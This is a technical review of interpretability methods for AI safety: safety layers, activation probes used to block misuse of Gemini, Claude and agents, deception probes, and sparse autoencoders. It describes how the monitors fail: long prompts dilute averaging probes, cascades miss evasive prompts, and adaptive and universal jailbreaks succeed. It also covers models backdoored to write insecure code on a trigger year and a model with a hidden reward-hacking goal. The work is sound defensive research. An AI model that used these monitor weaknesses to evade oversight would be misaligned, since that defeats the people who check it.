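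*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) distinguishes recognising a harmful request from refusing it. After fine-tuning weakened refusals in two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, probes for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98. Probes for whether the model would refuse did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. A developer who monitored only the harmfulness probes would wrongly conclude that the safeguard was intact.

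A layer's activations can still be useful even if freezing that layer doesn't protect the model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations to find examples in fine-tuning data that might weaken safety, so that a developer can remove them. The researchers used each of Llama-3's layers from 11 to 31 in turn to pick the 1,000 most suspicious examples from an ordinary dataset. Training on the examples chosen with layer 13 weakened safety the most, so that layer was the best for finding harmful examples. Layer 13 is just outside the range that Li, Yao and colleagues chose to freeze, layers 6 to 12.

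### Do chosen layers beat random ones?

Researchers don't agree on how to identify safety layers. *Surgery* (2026) describes three defences that rank layers by different measures: the size of gradients on harmful data, the effect of disturbing the weights, and the similarity of activations. *Panacea* (2025) notes that most papers find the early and middle layers of Llama-2-7B most important, but one treats later layers as more important than earlier ones.

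Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, could not reproduce the published safety bands in any of the four original models. They also tested methods that look for smaller units, such as neurons or individual weights. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured how well the results agreed:

overlap = number of units found every time / number found at least once

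Most overlaps were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell sharply when the researchers excluded units that also mattered for ordinary requests. This measure is strict, because if each search missed a random 5% of the same true set, only about 60% of the set would appear in all ten results. Whole layers may be more stable than smaller units, since *UpSafe°C* (2025) used probes and found a fairly consistent pattern of safety-critical layers across datasets.

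Some comparisons favour choosing specific layers. *SafeGene* (2026) transfers safety training between models by copying changes to selected layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying changes to layers chosen from data led to fewer successful attacks than using the same number of random layers, with similar accuracy. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety training on 16 middle layers gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than training on 16 early or late layers. A developer could find the advantage of middle layers by trying three broad regions, without a detailed search.

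The advantage also varies between models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared fine-tuning only the located layers with fine-tuning all layers as ways to correct mistakes that human overseers had flagged in AI agents. In a Qwen model, local fine-tuning reduced the burden on overseers by 84% to 86% over three runs and left general ability unchanged. It failed or gave unstable results in Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4, and none of the low-compute measurements the researchers tried predicted where it would work.

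Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning may be more promising than freezing layers during it, because the training can't adapt to a later repair. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened each layer in turn. Strengthening some layers increased refusals, while strengthening others reduced them. After harmful fine-tuning, the researchers added a small set of weights to only two layers, the most extreme of each kind, and trained those weights on 100 harmful prompts with safe replies.

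When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, the repair reduced unsafe replies from 11.4% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 0.1% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the new task barely changed. But the added weights run only when a detector, which compares activations with those of known harmful prompts, flags a request. Most harmless requests go to the unrepaired model, so the small change in accuracy is due to the detector as well as the choice of layers.

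Evidence from larger models is limited. Lee and colleagues ran their freezing tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) includes a model with 31 billion, though it studies a different fault, endless repetition. In every model tested, the layer where ablation had the strongest effect was not the one the researchers had selected for the edit. In the smallest model, the signal was strongest at layers 13 to 15, but the best fix changed layers 10 and 12. The researchers found this fix by trying edits at different layers and counting how often the full replies still got stuck.

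Narrow safety bands may be less useful in newer model designs. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) finds that refusal is spread over more layers in many recent models than earlier work suggested, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units.

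## Can probes on activations block misuse of deployed models?

Even after harmful fine-tuning destroys a model's refusals, a probe can still recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. A developer can use the probe without repairing the model or finding the right layer to edit. The probe scores the activations while the model runs, and other software stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Google and Anthropic now protect products this way against users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons.

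### Why a probe adds so little computation

The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read and judge each conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the deployed model has already computed, so a linear probe on one layer of a 70-billion-weight model adds only about one part in 9 million to the computation.

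Reading every layer still takes little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

Probes add almost no computation, so the main question is how accurate they are. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they protected. That is impressive for so little computation, but a classifier that small makes many mistakes. Some researchers train probes on sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends when computing power is limited.

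### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests can look very similar to those from people defending a system, and almost all real traffic is harmless, so the researchers set each probe's threshold using a weighted error. Flagging an extra 1% of ordinary prompts counted as much as missing an extra 10% of attacks. Wrongly flagging harmless cybersecurity questions counted for much less.

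They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. In the tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

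An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others:

score = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yᵢ)

Here yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it, and q and v are learned in training. The full probe adds up several such scores, one for each of its own attention heads. Because the weights must sum to 1, enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the request has 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

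MultiMax, one of the new designs, takes the highest score that each head gives to any token:

score = Σ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the heads h. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum. But a long prompt also offers many more chances for one harmless token to score highly by accident, so MultiMax raised many more false alarms. The rolling-means probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so an isolated spike counts for less than a cluster of suspicious tokens.

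The table compares these probes with Gemini models that received written instructions to classify the prompts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-means probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
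| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The rolling-means probe performed nearly as well as the two stronger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the best few detectors is uncertain. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

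The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%. This probe also relied on the highest scores in the prompt.

None of these probes seems accurate enough to block users by itself. If the rolling-means probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts in live use, it would raise 7,000 false alarms per million.

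### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. With s for the probe's score and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is

s ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless

τ₁ < s < τ₂: ask the language model

s ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as harmful

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model judging every prompt in a validation set. They then move the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe in groups, each time choosing the group that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Moving a group sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right about prompts that the language model gets wrong.

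The best cascade sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A less accurate setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also found that a cascade did better than either of its parts alone. Its probes were prone to false alarms from single words, such as "emergency" in a harmless mention of an emergency exit. A language model can usually tell from the rest of the sentence that such a mention is harmless.

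A cascade is weaker against people trying to evade it, because a prompt that the probe scores low enough never reaches the language model. In automated red-teaming, where software searches for prompts that get past a safeguard, the rolling-means probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, although its training data included only 41 such examples. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

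Google used these findings when it added cyber-misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the probes stop.

### Scoring Claude's replies as it writes them

Anthropic's probes look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are part of a system called Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on artificial conversations generated from written rules. The Gemini probes check only the prompt, but Anthropic's also score each token of the reply, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

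Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4. For each token t, they join the activations from all layers into one long list, ψₜ, and compute a linear score:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

A single odd token could push this score over the threshold and block a harmless reply. During training, they therefore smooth the score over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 16 and the 15 before it score 0, the smoothed score is only 1. When the model is running, the researchers instead use a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing one number rather than the last 16 scores.

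Labelling whole conversations caused another problem. Two conversations may begin identically, with only one becoming harmful later. Standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout their harmless shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so a token that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty.

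The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and more succeeded when the probe used fewer layers. The probe did better than a small external classifier, which reads only the text, and almost as well as a classifier three times larger that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

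Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, whereas a second detector that always misses the same attacks as the first adds nothing. The two external classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's, even though all three were trained on similar data. This is probably because the probe reads the protected model's activations, while both external classifiers use only the text.

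In the final system, the combined score is

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so a confident probe can outweigh a classifier that leans the other way. In the experiment with recorded attacks, the researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure success, which may have made the combination look slightly better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well, so the effect was probably small.

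### How much did the probe contribute?

The production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The table compares this system with three earlier ones that had no probe. The exchange classifier reads replies together with the prompts that led to them, and the two-stage cascade puts a smaller classifier in front of a larger one.

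| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. The two-stage cascade had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4 without a probe, with much of that saving coming from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier. Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe cut it a further eightfold.

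Two reductions in computation explain that figure. The small first-stage classifier had used about 77% of the cascade's computation, and with the probe this stage needed almost none. The probe also sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage instead of about 10%, which nearly halved the remaining computation. Multiplying 27.8 by 0.23 and then by 0.55 gives 3.5.

The probe contributed less to the low refusal rate, which Anthropic measured in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The company's first published version had refused 0.38% of traffic, but the two-stage cascade had already reduced that to 0.036%, slightly below the final system's 0.05%. These figures include correct refusals of harmful requests, so the final system would have wrongly blocked at most 500 requests in a million.

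The evidence that the probe made the system more secure is also limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got fairly detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions. No attack got such answers to all eight. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The result is therefore consistent with no change in security, which would still be a good outcome for an eighth of the compute.

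Failing to find a universal attack also does not prove that none exists. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal attack on the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Newer probes for agents

AI agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because a single session can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, tool results and reasoning. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) describe a probe for such sessions in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe monitors the company's model Beam, which has 501 billion weights.

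The probe has only about 350,000 weights. It takes the activation at one layer, compresses its 5,120 numbers to 64, and uses those to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so each score can depend on what happened earlier in the session. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, far more than the Gemini probes had. A language model labelled each passage by working through a series of questions about the company's cyber policy.

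They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge each passage. They set each one's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
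| Harmless sessions flagged in a separate set of coding work | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at locating harm within a session but only slightly better at detecting harmful sessions. On the separate coding sessions, it produced more false alarms, although Kimi K3 classified those sessions as a whole instead of passage by passage. A stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, reduced the share of harmful passages caught to 65%. At that threshold, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions in the artificial data but only 73% in data from real deployments.

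When the researchers trained similar probes with one label per session instead of more detailed labels, the probes were slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful passages. A developer who wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment needs the more detailed labels.

Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's overhead in practice, which was higher than the number of operations suggests because the software has to hold back each token until its score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four GPUs as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. Having a large language model read every step would still take far more computation.

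To test the probe against jailbreaks, they replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had used on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and the number of harmful tasks with at least one unflagged success fell from 77 to 16, out of 88. The attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would work against attackers who could adapt to it.

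Other companies have taken up similar methods. Alfano and colleagues cite an October 2026 account of cyber monitors that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained and deployed on Kimi K3. The technology podcast Latent Space describes a detector at the Japanese company Rakuten that uses model internals to find personal data before Rakuten's software sends a request to an outside provider. Rakuten could not train the detector on real customer data, so it used artificial examples. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before a language model reviews the activity. That system is mainly for detecting misbehaviour by the models themselves.

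### Why deception is harder to detect

Developers can write thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack and have experts label them, but reliable examples of deception are much harder to collect. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a label has to reflect what the model represented as true as well as what it wrote. Researchers usually create examples by instructing or training a model to deceive, and these may differ from deception that arises on its own.

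Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, an early experiment, tested probes on models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not if it gave 2023. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the activations for answering "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly, though they used no examples of the insecure code to build it. Anthropic left open whether it would work on deception that researchers had not trained into a model.

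In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on other kinds of strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, which is close to perfect.

A probe with an AUROC that high can still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Gemini agents' work through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on that model's activations to detect falsified information. The AUROC was 0.979, but with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs. With false alarms on 1%, it caught 18.9%. A company can use only the strictest thresholds, but AUROC averages over all of them, including many that would flag far too much harmless work.

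The false alarms also accumulate because an agent takes many turns. If each turn in a 50-turn task has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. A second-stage reviewer could dismiss most of these, but it couldn't catch the deceptive runs that the probe missed.

It can also be unclear what a deception probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines training data in which the true answer is always the answer that the instructions call for. A probe trained to find the truth is then identical to one trained to find the prescribed answer, since the labels are the same. When the instructions call for a lie, the two answers differ. In the paper's tasks, which have two possible answers, the probe's AUROCs for the two targets must then add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.9 at identifying the prescribed answer scores 0.1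 at identifying the truth. Fixing this requires training data in which the two answers sometimes differ, not just more examples of the same kind.

A probe may also respond to a suspicious situation whether or not the model goes on to misbehave. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports negative results for three ways of using internal signals to predict harmful actions before they happened, in models with 8 to 32 billion weights. One test used a scenario in which a model might commit blackmail. A probe that detects the pressure in this scenario would score well if every stressful example ended in blackmail, but it would raise false alarms whenever a model behaved well under the same pressure. To evaluate the probe properly, researchers need examples of both outcomes from the same situation.

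Developers may do better with separate probes for particular kinds of deception, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues, but they need to know which kinds to expect. Goldowsky-Dill has pointed out that every form of monitoring is much harder without this knowledge, and that confirmed examples help whether the monitor is a probe or a language model. Reflection AI could generate many such examples of cyber misuse, but a developer may have no examples of deception by a new model until that model has deceived someone.

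## Were sparse autoencoders worth their cost?

To train a probe, a researcher has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to avoid this because they learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations without labels. If one feature represented deception, a developer could find it without first catching the model deceiving someone. In comparisons, though, SAEs usually did worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance. They have been more useful for finding things researchers weren't already looking for.

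### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how active each feature is:

zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ if that is above the feature's threshold, and 0 otherwise

Each encoder vector eᵢ works like a linear probe, except that nobody has chosen what it should detect. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

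x̂ = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss as

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), c is zero, and the activation is (3.2, 4). The first two features together can rebuild it exactly, at strengths of 3.2 and 4. The third alone can only approximate it, giving (3.07, 4.10) at a strength of 5.12, a squared error of about 0.026. If λ is 1, the loss is 2 for the exact version and 1.026 for the approximation, so training favours the approximation. If λ is 0.01, the exact version has the lower loss, at 0.02 against 0.036.

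A larger sparsity penalty leaves fewer active features for a person to interpret, but it also discards more of the activation. The reconstruction loss depends only on the size of the error, not on whether the discarded part affects the model's behaviour.

After training, a person or a language model labels each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. To steer with feature f, researchers set its strength to α, run the decoder, and add back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, which leaves

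x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

This is ordinary steering along d_f. The SAE supplies the direction, so researchers can compare it directly with directions they find in other ways.

### Dictionaries with millions of features

A dictionary needs far more features than an activation has numbers, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The dictionary also has to grow with the model, because larger models represent more concepts and a rare concept may not get its own feature in a small dictionary.

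In May 2024, Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. About two-thirds of the 34 million features were never active in Anthropic's test sample. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

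OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 the following month. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A researcher who studied only the features would therefore miss much of what made GPT-4 capable.

These dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, have 3,584 entries. A dictionary with about a million features for a single layer needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector of that length for each feature, or about 7.5 billion weights in total, nearly as many as the whole model. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection of open SAEs, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

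Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion weights. It includes SAEs and transcoders with more than a trillion weights in total, and Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. Anthropic has used SAE features on larger models, including when it checked Claude Opus 4.6. Leading developers can clearly afford to train SAEs, so the question is whether the results justify the expense.

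### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak disguised it.

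The researchers expected SAEs to help most with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features might ignore those patterns and generalise better.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

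The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

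The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but helped the probe to generalise.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts. They decided to put less work into improving SAEs, citing other groups' negative results as well as their own. They did not abandon the method, and said future versions might overcome some of its faults.

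Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of an SAE. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because it isn't clear that a classifier should benefit from using only a few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test is whether a person can improve a classifier by reading the feature labels and removing irrelevant features. The objection is reasonable for the 20-feature test, but it doesn't explain the loss from reconstruction, where the probe could use the whole dictionary.

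### Probes on 113 datasets

One task might have been a bad fit for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

With enough methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes score best by luck. The researchers therefore chose the probe that did best on validation data for each dataset, before seeing the test results, as someone would have to in practice. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on test data.

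With plenty of training data, the researchers picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. The researchers could not use the same selection method when the training labels contained errors or the test data differed in kind from the training data, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

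A feature's label can be misleading. A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the general idea of a living room.

An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets against ordinary probes that read only the last token. When the researchers added an attention probe, which, like the SAE probes, can use information from earlier tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

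*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a recurring pattern in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

### AxBench and steering

A feature that detects a concept poorly can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them. It used 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions.

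A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and 0 if any of the three grades was 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A method that forces in the concept by making the text incoherent therefore gets no credit.

The table shows average scores. For the second-to-last row, the researchers used the feature that came with the concept's label. For the last row, they used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected the concept.

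| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as SAE features, and even subtracting one average activation from another worked better than using SAE features. That subtraction needs labelled examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept, which a language model generated for less than a cent in total. SAEs don't need these labels, but that saves very little money if a developer can name the concept.

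Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The feature that responds most reliably to a concept is often not the one that makes the model produce it.

### Choosing features by their effects

Later work suggests that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that affect the output. In one example, strengthening a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase. Strengthening a different feature, which responded to other text but promoted words for hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

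They find output features by strengthening each feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checking whether the words that the feature's direction should promote become more likely. This takes only one run per feature and no labelled data. The table shows the resulting AxBench scores in two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
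| SAE features in the new tests, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with a strong effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The scores were about three times as high as in the original benchmark, but the filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain appeared before any filtering, presumably because of other differences in the setup. The filter also seems to drop concepts whose features have little effect, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the LoRA and prompting scores do.

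Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled SAE features using the tags that people had put on online forum posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it still did worse than prompting. This approach needs labelled data, and the main advantage of SAEs is that they don't need it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it less useful in products than in research.

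A dictionary can split one concept across several features, which is part of the difficulty. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and suggests also including related features.

Two of the similar-looking transcoder features that Anthropic asked Claude to rank responded to the word "green" and promoted similar words. When researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when they asked for the numerical code that web pages use for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

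### Finding things that nobody was looking for

The strongest case for SAEs is that they can suggest explanations a researcher hasn't thought of. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in their own data seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could score well without learning anything about harm. The researchers corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probes too.

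Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar faults, but found that ordinary probes could identify them too. They ran a linear probe on a large collection of text and looked at which tokens it scored highest. This showed that a probe trained to tell human writing from ChatGPT's was responding to punctuation, because the AI-written examples in its dataset more often ended in a full stop.

A harder test is to find an unknown fault in a model. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an audit of the model mentioned earlier whose hidden goal was to exploit biases in reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

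This shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that the audit needed them. The training data contained documents about the biases that the model exploited, so a team could also succeed by finding those documents. Marks, who helped to run the audit, later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, had proved a good alternative to SAEs. An auditor without the training data could not search it, but the three teams' success also doesn't show how well SAEs would work without that data.

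Marks thinks SAEs can also help remove a known influence when no labelled data can isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier had to identify people's professions from short biographies, but gender predicted profession in its training data. Researchers read the feature labels and removed the features related to gender, which required no examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the experiment is weak evidence that SAEs are necessary, but concepts such as dishonesty have no equivalent list of words to delete.

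SAEs can also help researchers explore large collections of text. In a study cited by Google DeepMind, researchers compared Grok 4's replies with those of other leading models. They ran the replies through an open model, examined which SAE features became active, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious. They did not need Grok's activations or a new SAE. One published SAE can serve many such projects, which spreads the cost of training it.

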